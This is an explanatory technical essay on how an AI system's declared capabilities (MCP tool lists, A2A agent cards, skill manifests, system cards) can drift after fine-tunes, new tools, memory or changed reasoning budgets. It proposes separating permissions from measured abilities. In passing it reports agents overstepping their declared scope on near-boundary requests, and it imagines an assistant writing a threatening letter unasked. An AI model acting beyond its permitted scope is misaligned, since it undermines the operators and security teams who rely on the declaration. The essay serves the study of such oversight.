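# Keeping an AI system's declared capabilities stable across updates

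## Declared capabilities and the updates that can change them

The declared capability set of an AI system is the list of things its provider states it can do, in a form that people or software rely on. A customer buys the system for what is on the list, a security team approves it partly for what is missing, and other programs read the list to decide which jobs to send it. The list is hard to keep accurate because the system keeps changing. Developers retrain the model, operators connect new tools and adjust settings, and some systems store notes that alter their later answers. After any such change, the system may be able to do something the list omits, or unable to do something it includes. The problem has no settled name. Work on it comes from software verification, access control, cryptography and the statistics of testing, and much of the formal work dates from 2025 and 2026.

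For example, an invoice assistant in a company's accounts department has three declared capabilities: reading invoices, looking up suppliers, and drafting e-mails. The clerks rely on it for the amounts and due dates it extracts from scanned pages. The security team approved it because no declared capability changes a record or sends a message (a clerk presses "send"). Over the following year, the assistant receives three updates: a fine-tune (further training of the model) on the company's own correspondence, a tool that edits supplier records, and a longer reasoning budget, which lets the model work through more intermediate text before it answers.

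### The parts of a deployed system

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes a model, which turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects them. A declaration almost always describes the system, though people often call the whole system "the model". The invoice assistant's system has seven parts, and an update can change any of them.

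| Part | What it is | An update to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds | The vendor fine-tunes the model |
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before each request | The operator adds a rule about foreign currencies |
| Tools | Functions outside the model that the model can ask for | The operator connects a function that edits supplier records |
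| Memory | Stored text that outlasts a session | The assistant saves a note that one supplier always bills in dollars |
| Orchestration code | The program that assembles the prompt, calls the model and passes results along | A developer makes it retry failed lookups |
| Permissions | The actions that the runtime, the conventional software around the model, will carry out on request | An administrator gives the assistant's database account write access |
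| Serving settings | Choices made when the system runs, such as the reasoning budget, the filters and the fallback model | The operator doubles the reasoning budget |

Different people control different rows. The vendor may replace the weights without the operator's involvement, and a database administrator can widen a permission without knowing that an AI system uses the account. For the declaration, a change to any row counts as an update, even if no one announces a new version.

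Memory is the difficult row in the table because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort this kind of adaptation by where the change is stored. A model picks up information within one session and loses it at the end. A system with an external store carries notes from one session into the next. In methods still under research, the weights themselves change in response to use. They write *z* for the internal state of the system (memories, weights, earlier inputs and outputs) and p(· | *z*, *x*) for the distribution of outputs that the system gives to an input *x*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution of answers to a given question stays the same over time. Testing before release assumes a frozen system, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue, and a system with memory is no longer frozen once it saves its first note. They set aside one-off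 fine-tunes and new releases because their subject is adaptation that nobody orders, but the notation also covers those updates, since a fine-tune is a deliberate change to *z*.

### What a declaration looks like today

**A tool list.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for programs called servers to offer tools to a language model. A server declares its tools by returning a list on request. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has a single entry, `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an input schema with one required text field for a city name or zip code. Software can check a request against the schema, but it cannot check in the same way the description that the model relies on to choose a tool.

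The model therefore relies on the list, and so does the client program that fetches it. The user relies on it too, since Model Context Protocol advises applications to make clear which tools they expose to the model and to let a person refuse a call. None of them can treat the list as permanent, because the specification allows it to change over time. The list may also differ according to the caller's authorization, so a clerk and an administrator may receive different lists from the same server. Any statement about which tools a server declares must therefore specify a time and a caller. The example response also has a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so a client may keep using a copy for five minutes. The July 2026 version of the protocol introduced an optional call that lets a client learn a server's capabilities before doing anything else (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

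Companies also collect such lists in catalogues. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes the files that a customer submits to Agent Registry, a service that validates tool lists and agent descriptions against the published formats and then indexes them for search. A tool entry can include hints, such as that the tool only reads data. Where the hints are missing, the format's default is that the tool may modify its environment, possibly permanently. This validation catches malformed entries, but a false description in the right format would pass. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to distrust a tool's behavioural hints unless they trust the server that supplied them.

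Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one AI agent hand work to another. Each agent publishes an agent card, usually at a fixed web address. The sample card in the A2A specification is for a fictional "GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent", version 1.2.0, with two skills: planning driving routes around live traffic and drawing personalised maps. Each skill has a description, keywords, example requests and the file types it accepts and returns. Despite its name, the card's `capabilities` field covers features of the protocol, such as whether the agent can stream its answer. The things the agent can do for a client appear under `skills`.

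The `capabilities` field is also more binding than the `skills` field. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls `capabilities` "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent that does not list push notifications must return a specific error when a client asks for them. Ghumare describes the example requests under `skills` as closer to product copy than to documentation. The specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" and as behaviours at which the agent "is likely to succeed", and it does not call for a success rate or an account of any test.

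Yet other agents act on the skills field. According to A2A, client agents parse the card to judge whether an agent suits a task, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes them delegating work without a human in between. The card is also nearly all the information they have, since Ghumare notes that the protocol hides the other agent's tools, memory and model. If the vendor of the invoice assistant replaced its model without updating the card, an agent that routes invoices to it would see no sign of the change there.

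Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) argues that providers design capability declarations for discovery and routing, but people rely on them as though they were enforced. Its example is a weather agent that declares one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. A question about today's weather in Paris falls within the declaration, and a request to schedule a meeting falls outside it. Red Hat also treats a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston as outside, because historical totals are not current conditions, and reports that agents overstep most often on requests like this one, which fall just outside the declaration. The post gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The example does show that a one-line description leaves room for disagreement about its scope even before any update.

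In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each skill to include a file that begins with a name and a description. It gives the example of `pdf-processing`, which extracts text from PDFs, fills in forms and merges files. At start-up, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). It uses these to decide whether a task needs a skill, and opens the full instructions only after deciding to use it. If the description is poor, the agent may therefore fail to use a skill that works.

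An optional and still experimental field lists tools that the skill may run without further approval, such as `git` commands or reading files. The format defines this field only as pre-approval and does not bar the agent from asking for other tools.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) uses a stricter manifest, which lists capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as `net.egress` for sending data over the network and `fs.read` for reading files. The manifest also records the strength of the evidence for that list on a four-level scale: unverified, declared, tested, formal. The relying party here is the runtime, which requires human approval for every irreversible action of an unverified skill and requires it less often for skills at higher levels. An error in this manifest has more direct consequences than an error in product copy, because it can let an irreversible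 action run without human approval.

Developers of large models publish system cards, which are long reports on what a new model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Some of its statements set upper limits on capability. For example, Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Customers use system cards to choose a model, and outside researchers use them to see what the developer measured. Anthropic also ties its risk testing to the framework it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

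Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. A result for one need not hold for the other, so Anthropic states in each section of their system card which of the two it tested. A declaration can also go out of date within days without any retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the predecessors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is dated 9 June. Two days later, the company changed a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. The safeguard now hands such requests to a different model, and Anthropic had to revise passages throughout the card. Similarly, when filters detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Fable 5 as a product then performs about as well as Opus 4.8. What Fable 5 can do in that field therefore depends on a serving setting.

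### Three updates to the invoice assistant

Suppose the invoice assistant has a tool list with three entries and an agent card with three skills, and both were accurate on the day of approval.

In the first update, the vendor fine-tunes the model on two years of the company's outgoing e-mail so that its drafts match the company's tone. The tool list and the card stay the same. However, the assistant may no longer extract the right total from a badly scanned invoice, even though the new training didn't cover that task. It may also have learned something from the e-mails that nobody meant to teach it, such as how the company words a payment approval.

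Adding the record-editing tool makes the three-entry declaration out of date until someone adds a fourth entry. But the assistant can now both read invoices, which outsiders write and which usually include bank details, and edit supplier records. Four separate entries may not describe what it can do with that combination. The security team approved "look up suppliers" on the understanding that the assistant could not alter the records it looked up.

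The longer reasoning budget changes one number in a configuration file. It involves no new tools or training, and few operators would think of it as a new version. But it gives the model more room to work before it answers, so the model might complete tasks that it used to fail, including some that people assumed were out of its reach when they approved it. It might also get worse at some tasks. In the June card, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort". This is only one benchmark, but it shows that more reasoning does not always help.

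The new tool affects permission, meaning what the runtime will carry out if the model calls for it. The fine-tune and the longer budget affect ability, meaning what the system manages to do at a given success rate and with a given effort. Change notices and signatures can reveal edits to a tool list or a card, but the fine-tune and the longer budget involve no edits to either.

### Specification, invariant and proof

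We can answer some questions about the assistant more strongly than a round of testing would allow, but doing so requires three ideas from the mathematics of software.

A *specification* states what a system must do, or must never do, precisely enough that every run of the system either satisfies or violates it. For example, "Every action the runtime carries out reads the invoice folder, reads the supplier table or saves a draft" is a specification, but "The assistant handles invoices responsibly" is too vague to be one.

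An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. If the assistant starts with no undeclared permissions, and no update can add a permission without declaring it, then the thousandth version has no undeclared permissions either, and nobody has to inspect the earlier versions to know this.

A *formal proof* is a series of statements, each of which follows by fixed rules from stated assumptions or earlier statements. A small program can check every step, so the reader need not trust the person or machine that produced the proof. The reader still has to examine the specification and the assumptions, because the proof establishes the specification only if the assumptions hold.

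Metere's central definition, capability containment, requires the manifest to declare every capability that appears anywhere in the record of a session. Formally, this is *C* ⊆ *D*, where *C* is the set of capabilities in the record and *D* is the set in the manifest. The record includes requests that the runtime refused. If the invoice assistant asks to edit a supplier record before anyone has granted that permission, the session violates containment even if the runtime refuses the request and the supplier record stays unchanged. The same session would satisfy a weaker specification that counted only the actions carried out. Both specifications are reasonable, but the wording matters because a proof of the weaker one does not prove the stronger.

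Metere treats the language model as an unpredictable adversary rather than trying to verify it, and assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. An action that reached the supplier database by some other route would therefore fall outside the guarantee. Containment also does not ensure that the assistant keeps its declared capabilities. An assistant that could no longer read invoices and made no tool calls would still satisfy it.

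## Permission, ability and behaviour

In the manifest that Metere proposes, a capability is an action the runtime permits, such as sending data over the network. In a system card, it is something the model managed to do in a test. When accounts clerks say that the assistant can read invoices, they mostly mean that it does so every morning. An update can change any one of these without changing the others. If a declaration does not specify which meaning applies, the security team and the clerks may disagree about whether it is true.

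### Permission

The word "capability" entered computing as a term for a permission, meaning an action that the runtime will carry out on request. Levy, in *Early Capability Architectures*, dates this use to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a supervisor (roughly, the core of an operating system) for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it. To use the object, a program gave the entry's number, and the supervisor looked up the object and the rights. A program could also start a subordinate program, which began with an empty list. The parent could copy entries into that list, but only from its own.

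A C-list does not record how well a program uses its permissions. An entry giving a program the right to write to a segment remains accurate even if the program fills that segment with nonsense. But the list is complete, so anyone who reads it knows every object the program can use directly.

In many ordinary systems, by contrast, a program requests a file by name, and the operating system checks which account the program is running under. The invoice assistant's database access works this way. If its lookup tool passes on whatever query the model generates, and an administrator gives the assistant's account write access, the assistant gains a permission that appears on no list. An auditor has to work it out from the account's rights and the tool's code.

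### Ability and behaviour

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget or training that a tester uses to find out the best a system can do. Let *T* be a collection of task items with a rule for scoring each attempt, τ the required success rate, and *e* the elicitation budget. For each elicitation method *h*, let *s*(*h*) be the share of items in *T* that the system gets right when the tester uses *h*. The system has the ability (*T*, τ, *e*) if *s*(*h*) ≥ τ for at least one method *h* within the budget *e*.

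Behaviour is what the system usually does. For a task with a scoring rule, it is *s*(*h*₀), where *h*₀ is the everyday prompt and settings. If *h*₀ is within the budget, the best method does at least as well as *h*₀, so poor everyday results do not rule out an ability. Behaviour also includes tendencies that have no right answer, such as how often the assistant adds a remark nobody asked for.

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on a batch of badly scanned invoices. With nine of them, the assistant gets 20% of the totals right. With the tenth, which tells it to transcribe the page before answering, it gets 95% right. If the threshold is 90%, the assistant has the ability, because one method within the budget reaches it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over a distribution of prompts. The average here is 27.5%, so by that measure the capability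 is not present, though the paper uses the term "latent" for what prompting or steering can still bring out. The average is more useful for predicting the results of clerks who will never find the tenth prompt, but a security team should use the maximum, because an attacker may find that prompt.

The threshold needs similar care. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by a model's chance of solving them within a computing budget. Problems above one bound count as reliably solvable, those below a much lower bound count as practically impossible, and many fall in between. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. That helps someone who wants an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), because they can test each attempt. It is of little use to the clerks, who can't tell a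 wrong total from a right one by looking.

Some recent papers do not separate ability from behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's "consistent behavioral pattern" over groups of similar test items. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This makes a claim easy to check, but a protocol with one everyday prompt measures only *s*(*h*₀).

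### When success counts as ability

A system can also pass a test by accident. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added anything. A model that memorised the test answers in training can also give right answers without working them out. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with a simple view, on which a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. That view would count both models as able to do the task they were tested on.

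They therefore add a condition from the philosophy of human abilities, where one long-standing idea is that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model is able to do X if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. They call being directed at X "trying" for convenience and take no position on whether models really try.

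Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration is irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should answer 57, and should answer 58 if 23 becomes 24. If the tester only rewords the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", the answer should still be 57. Similarly, suppose an assistant meant to extract invoice totals has learned to report the largest number on the page, which is usually the total. A tester could lengthen the customer's account number until it is the largest number. This assistant would then report the account number, whereas one that was extracting totals would give the same answer.

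To evaluate a model, the tester runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which turns a sequence of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat everything else, including content filters, as background. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together would lack it in that deployment. A declaration describes the whole system, so customers need to know what the model and filter can do together. The security team also needs to know what the model can do alone, because the ability would return if someone removed the filter.

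Harding and Sharadin raise a serious objection to their own account. Developers train chat models on human judgements of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training makes models much less likely to try harmful tasks, but it usually doesn't lower their success rate when they do try, and the right prompt or a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability. Yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, and the conditional analysis would then imply that the model is able to write hate speech. The evaluation procedure doesn't settle the matter either, because the tester would discard every output and have nothing to count. Philosophers have known counterexamples of this kind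 since Chisholm and Lehrer published theirs in the 1960s.

Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which Mandelkern and colleagues developed for human abilities in 2017. The test is whether the model has another action practically available that would, if tried, bring about the harmful one. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces a text that counts as the action. This gives the answer most people would expect for the perfectly trained model. But availability then comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how improbable an action must be before it no longer counts as available.

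An elicitation budget deals with the case more directly. If no prompt gets a model to do a task, the model lacks the ability under any budget that covers only prompting, but may have it under a budget that includes an hour of fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin come close to this idea when they suggest that the computing needed to fine-tune a model until it shows an ability could measure how hard that ability is to elicit, although they count the fine-tuned model as a new one. But the budget definition has no safeguard against accidental success, so the items in *T* should be new to the model, and the tester should vary them as Harding and Sharadin describe.

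### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks: 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?", 100 sensitive questions, 50 easy LeetCode programming problems, and 467 visual puzzles.

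Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, and in June it tended to reply with just "No". LeetCode accepted 52% of its programs as returned in March and 10% in June. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the sensitive questions directly (5%, down from 21%) and did about two percentage points better on the puzzles.

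In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in July that the study by Chen and colleagues had found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the study's prime test were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, while the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Even the long March answers listed possible divisors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes and that the update had only changed the guess. In the study's programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues had checked whether the output ran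 unedited, so the marks alone were enough to make a correct program fail.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper that October. They added composite numbers to the primes, scored the programs again after removing the surrounding text, and included new tasks, such as counting "happy numbers", which a person can identify by repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
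|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Programs without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Happy numbers, no request for reasoning | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, with a request for reasoning | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The revision's results on the programs support Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version wrote nine more correct programs than the March version, though the test had only 50 problems.

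The results of the prime number test are less clear. If the results on the original 500 numbers stayed the same, the June version classified nearly all the composites correctly, which fits a constant guess of "composite". The March version must have recognised about 70% of them, which does not fit a constant guess of "prime". The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. The revised set did not exclude numbers with small factors, and more than half of the composites in that range are even, so the last digit is often enough to identify a composite.

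The happy-number results are better evidence of a lost ability. When the prompt included one added request for reasoning, the March version passed a threshold of 80% and the June version fell far short of it. Another prompt might have restored the reasoning, so these results establish a loss only for a very small elicitation budget. That budget was still the relevant one for a user who had written the prompt in March.

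Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that users could suffer either way, because software built on GPT-4 might break when the model's behaviour changed. In slides from that October, they summarised their finding as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). James Zou, one of Chen's co-authors, did not declare a general decline either. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he says it is "very difficult to say, in general," whether either model was getting better or worse.

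A change in a model's behaviour can also repair a system built on it. The revised study included a ready-made agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures, GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the agent's code could not read.

In the revision, Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed. The June version of GPT-3.5 gave a different answer from the March version to 27% of the questions on an opinion survey. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June. They also compared answers one by one. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

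More recent designs measure tendencies on a separate scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) calls these tendencies propensities and presents tests for four, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's knowledge. More ability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for it, so the test items have a lower and an upper bound. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that, among systems with similar abilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. With such a scale, an evaluator could have recorded GPT-4's new terseness as a change of tendency instead of inferring it from a sharp drop in its score.

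Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes retesting a system after a delay, or without aids such as document retrieval, to find out which scores last. One proposed measure is the correlation, across subjects, between the system's original scores and its retest scores. This is too weak a check for a declaration, because the correlation would still be perfect if every score halved.

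### Three hard cases

Suppose the operator connects a payment tool to the invoice assistant, but every payment fails because the assistant writes the bank code in a form that the tool rejects. The assistant has permission to make payments, since the runtime would carry out a well-formed request. It lacks the ability at the operator's level of effort, and the logs contain no completed payments. A declaration based on logs or tests would therefore omit payments, and it would become false when a fine-tune fixed the bank codes. Nothing would prompt a review, because no permission would have changed. The declaration should therefore include payments as soon as the operator connects the tool.

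A model may be able to write working exploits even though its system has no tool for running code. The permission list covers only the system's own actions, so it looks harmless even though the assistant can save an exploit in a draft and a person can copy it and run it elsewhere. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and here the danger lies in what the user can do. The model's ability also matters for later updates, because once someone connects a tool that runs code, the system can both write an exploit and launch it.

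The third case is an ability that appears only with a larger budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) describes it with two sets. Structural capability, 𝒟, contains every decision rule (a way of turning inputs into actions) that the system's information, tools and permissions support. Finite capability, ℱₛ, contains the rules in 𝒟 that require no more than the budget *s*. If everything else stays fixed, a larger *s* can only add rules to ℱₛ, and any added rules come from 𝒟.

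Suppose the assistant can match a year of payments to invoices only after the operator doubles its reasoning budget. In Liu's terms, the rule was already in 𝒟, and the new setting brought it into ℱₛ. The statement "The assistant cannot match payments to invoices" was true of the system in use before the change and is false after it, while "The assistant cannot do this at the old budget" remains true. Whether the update added an ability therefore depends on whether the declaration specified a budget.

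More reasoning cannot fix every failure. If the scanner passes on only the first page of each invoice, the assistant receives the same input for two invoices with the same first page and different totals. Liu proves that accuracy on such a pair averages at most one half, however long the system reasons. Only new information, such as the second page, can raise it above that.

Liu also shows that a system can gain in 𝒟 and still do worse at its available budget. In the example, the task is to judge whether two bits differ. The old system receives only one bit, always answers "same", and is right half the time. The new system receives both and could be right every time, but at the available budget it can only produce the opposite of the correct answer. The example is contrived, since anyone could reverse the answers, but it refutes the assumption that a system with more information and tools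 must do at least as well on the same budget.

### What a declaration should state

The argument for declaring permissions is that the runtime enforces them and the list can be complete. If the system does something not on the list, the software has a fault, and an engineer can look for it. But the clerks cannot learn from the list whether the totals are right.

People and programs deal with a system's behaviour every day. The software that broke in June 2023 depended on an output format as well as on GPT-4's skill at programming. For some risks, a tendency matters more than an ability. For example, an assistant that writes a threatening letter to a supplier unasked is more worrying than one that is only able to write it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that recommend considering propensities. However, behaviour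 shifts with small changes in a prompt, and a list of everything a system usually does would rarely stay accurate for long.

Abilities matter to the clerks, who depend on the assistant's work, and to anyone worried about misuse. They also take a lot of work to establish, and the assistant may fail a test only because the tester didn't try hard enough.

On balance, a declaration should list permissions and abilities separately. The permission list should be closed, so that the runtime blocks anything not on it. Each entry in the ability list should give the task, the success rate and the elicitation effort. If the entry is a promise to customers, the success rate should be measured with the everyday prompt and settings, and the scoring rule should include any format that other software needs. This covers most of the behaviour that people rely on. It also removes much of the dispute over GPT-4's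 programs, since the model got worse at returning code that runs unedited but, on a small sample, got better at writing correct programs. Monitoring is better suited to tendencies that can't be expressed as a scored task.

For the invoice assistant, "reads invoices" would become two entries. One is permission to open files in the invoice folder. The other is the ability to extract the correct total and due date from, say, 97% of the company's scanned invoices, with the standing prompt and reasoning budget in use on the day of approval. If the operator doubles the budget, the permission stays the same, but someone has to measure the ability again.

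## What it means for a capability set to stay the same

The invoice assistant's declaration now lists permissions and abilities separately, and each ability has a success rate. When an update arrives, someone has to decide whether the declaration is still accurate. "The capabilities have stayed the same" can mean at least four different things, and after many updates it is true in only some of those senses.

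### Four meanings

Let *D* be the declared set on the day of approval and *C*′ the set of capabilities the system has after an update. Assume for now that the declaration was accurate, so the system had exactly the capabilities in *D* before the update.

- *Equality*: *C*′ = *D*. The system has gained nothing and lost nothing.
- *Containment*: *C*′ ⊆ *D*. The system can do nothing outside the declared set, though it may have lost something.
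- *Retention*: *D* ⊆ *C*′. The system can still do everything in the declared set, though it may have gained something.
- *Retention within a tolerance*: *s*′(*c*) ≥ *s*₀(*c*) − ε(*c*) for every ability *c* in *D*. Here *s*₀(*c*) is the score at approval, *s*′(*c*) is the score after the update, and ε(*c*) is the loss that the people who rely on *c* will accept. Declared permissions must all remain, because the runtime either carries out an action or refuses it.

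Two capability sets are equal when both containment and retention hold. Checking the tolerance condition requires scores as well as the sets. Like plain retention, the tolerance condition ignores any capabilities the system has gained.

Suppose the assistant scored 97% at extracting totals and due dates when it was approved, the declared score is also 97%, and the clerks will accept a loss of two points. The results for five possible updates are as follows.

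| Update | Equality | Containment | Retention | Retention within two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator moves the model to faster chips, and every output stays identical | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The operator connects the tool that edits supplier records | Broken | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| A fine-tune lowers the extraction score to 95.5% | Broken | Holds | Broken | Holds |
| An administrator removes access to the supplier table | Broken | Holds | Broken | Broken |
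| A longer reasoning budget lets the assistant match a year of payments to invoices, but extraction falls to 90% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Only the change of chips satisfies all four. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts such changes in a separate category. A new storage format or a faster way of doing the same calculations cannot alter a model's behaviour if the results are identical.

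The record-editing tool passes the clerks' test but fails the security team's. If the vendor reruns its old tests after connecting the tool and reports that nothing got worse, the report is accurate, but it doesn't help the security team because tests of declared abilities cannot detect new ones.

Even a system that does nothing satisfies containment. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with simulated robots in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They built a shield that checked each action against safety rules, and judged it by how many violations it prevented. It prevented 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks. However, one rule set a keep-out zone across the middle of the workspace, and the shield enforced it by discarding the robot's whole action on 75% to 100% of steps. The robot completed none of the six tasks. Qin and colleagues report this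 as a fault in their acceptance criterion, which left out task completion.

Retention has the opposite weakness, because a system that can do everything satisfies it. Equality avoids both problems, but it assumes that the declaration was accurate to begin with, which is unrealistic for abilities. The language model inside the assistant can probably translate a recipe too, and no list will cover every such ability.

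Containment and equality therefore need a stated universe *U*, the list of capabilities to check. Containment becomes *C*′ ∩ *U* ⊆ *D*. An engineer can work out *U* for permissions from the actions the runtime supports, but someone has to write the list of abilities, and containment still holds if the assistant gains an ability missing from that list.

### Names, cut-offs and effects

Whether a capability set has changed can depend on how specific its entries are. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 1,000 scanned invoices, of which 900 are printed and 100 are handwritten. Before a fine-tune, the assistant gets 891 printed and 79 handwritten invoices right. Afterwards it gets 900 and 70 right. It gets 970 right both times, so a declaration with the single entry "extracts totals from 97% of scanned invoices" is still true. If the declaration also had an entry for at least 75% accuracy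 on handwritten invoices, that entry would now be false.

The most detailed way to list capabilities treats every test item as its own entry. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this approach, which checks two versions' answers item by item, with a coarser capability profile. The profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how its success changes as tasks get harder.

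Neither measure implies the other. Two versions can have the same profile but make different mistakes. A new version can also give the same answers as the old one up to some level of difficulty and do much better at the next level. Its profile then changes a lot, although most of its answers stay the same.

For the item-by-item comparison, they suggest a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

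κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is how often the two versions agree, and *c*_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. The full measure uses the probabilities each version gives the possible answers, but a simpler form counts only the chosen answers. Suppose two versions each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 65% of the questions. If they agree on 90%, then one answer in ten has changed even though accuracy is the same, and κ is about 0.71.

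Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for general-purpose models, because such models should handle a wide range of tasks and item-by-item results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. That argument is weaker for the invoice assistant. Its job is narrow, the company can test it on its own invoices, and a clerk who deals with one supplier needs it to keep handling that supplier's invoices correctly.

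Broad names also make containment easier to satisfy. If the declaration listed "manages supplier data" instead of "looks up suppliers", the record-editing tool would fall inside it. This gives a provider who wants to avoid repeated approvals a reason to choose broad names, and a security team a reason to reject them.

If the cut-off for including an ability is a success rate of 0.70, a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 removes the ability from the set, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.71, which is twelve times as large, leaves the set unchanged. Similarly, an undeclared ability that rises from 0.69 to 0.71 breaks containment, although few users would notice the difference.

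A two-point difference may also come from which items are in the test. If the true success rate is 0.70 and the test has 500 items, the standard error is about 0.02. The same version could easily score 0.71 on one batch of items and 0.69 on another.

A tolerance fixes the problem with large losses. If the score at approval was 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.02, the new version must score at least 0.93. The boundary is still sharp, but it now depends on the previous score. Wherever the boundary lies, some good versions will be rejected. Qin and colleagues measured this for a gate that decides whether a retrained robot skill may replace the one in use. The gate rejected all twelve regressions they had deliberately introduced, but also 22.5% of the candidates with nothing wrong with them.

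Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the cut-off for calling a modified model new as mostly a policy choice, and they do not propose a number. They say the choice should take account of how many modified models would count as new under each possible cut-off.

Suppose the company that maintains the supplier database changes `lookup_supplier` so that a search with no match creates an empty record. The tool's name, description and input schema stay the same. If the declared set is a list of tool names, it has stayed the same in all four senses. But the assistant can now write to a table that the security team approved it only to read.

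A better list has one entry for each pair of a tool and an effect. The original set contains (`lookup_supplier`, read), and the new one also contains (`lookup_supplier`, create). Containment then fails, as it should, and retention holds because the clerks can still look up suppliers. Renaming the tool would change a list of names even though the assistant could do exactly what it did before. Listing effects is difficult because someone has to find out what they are.

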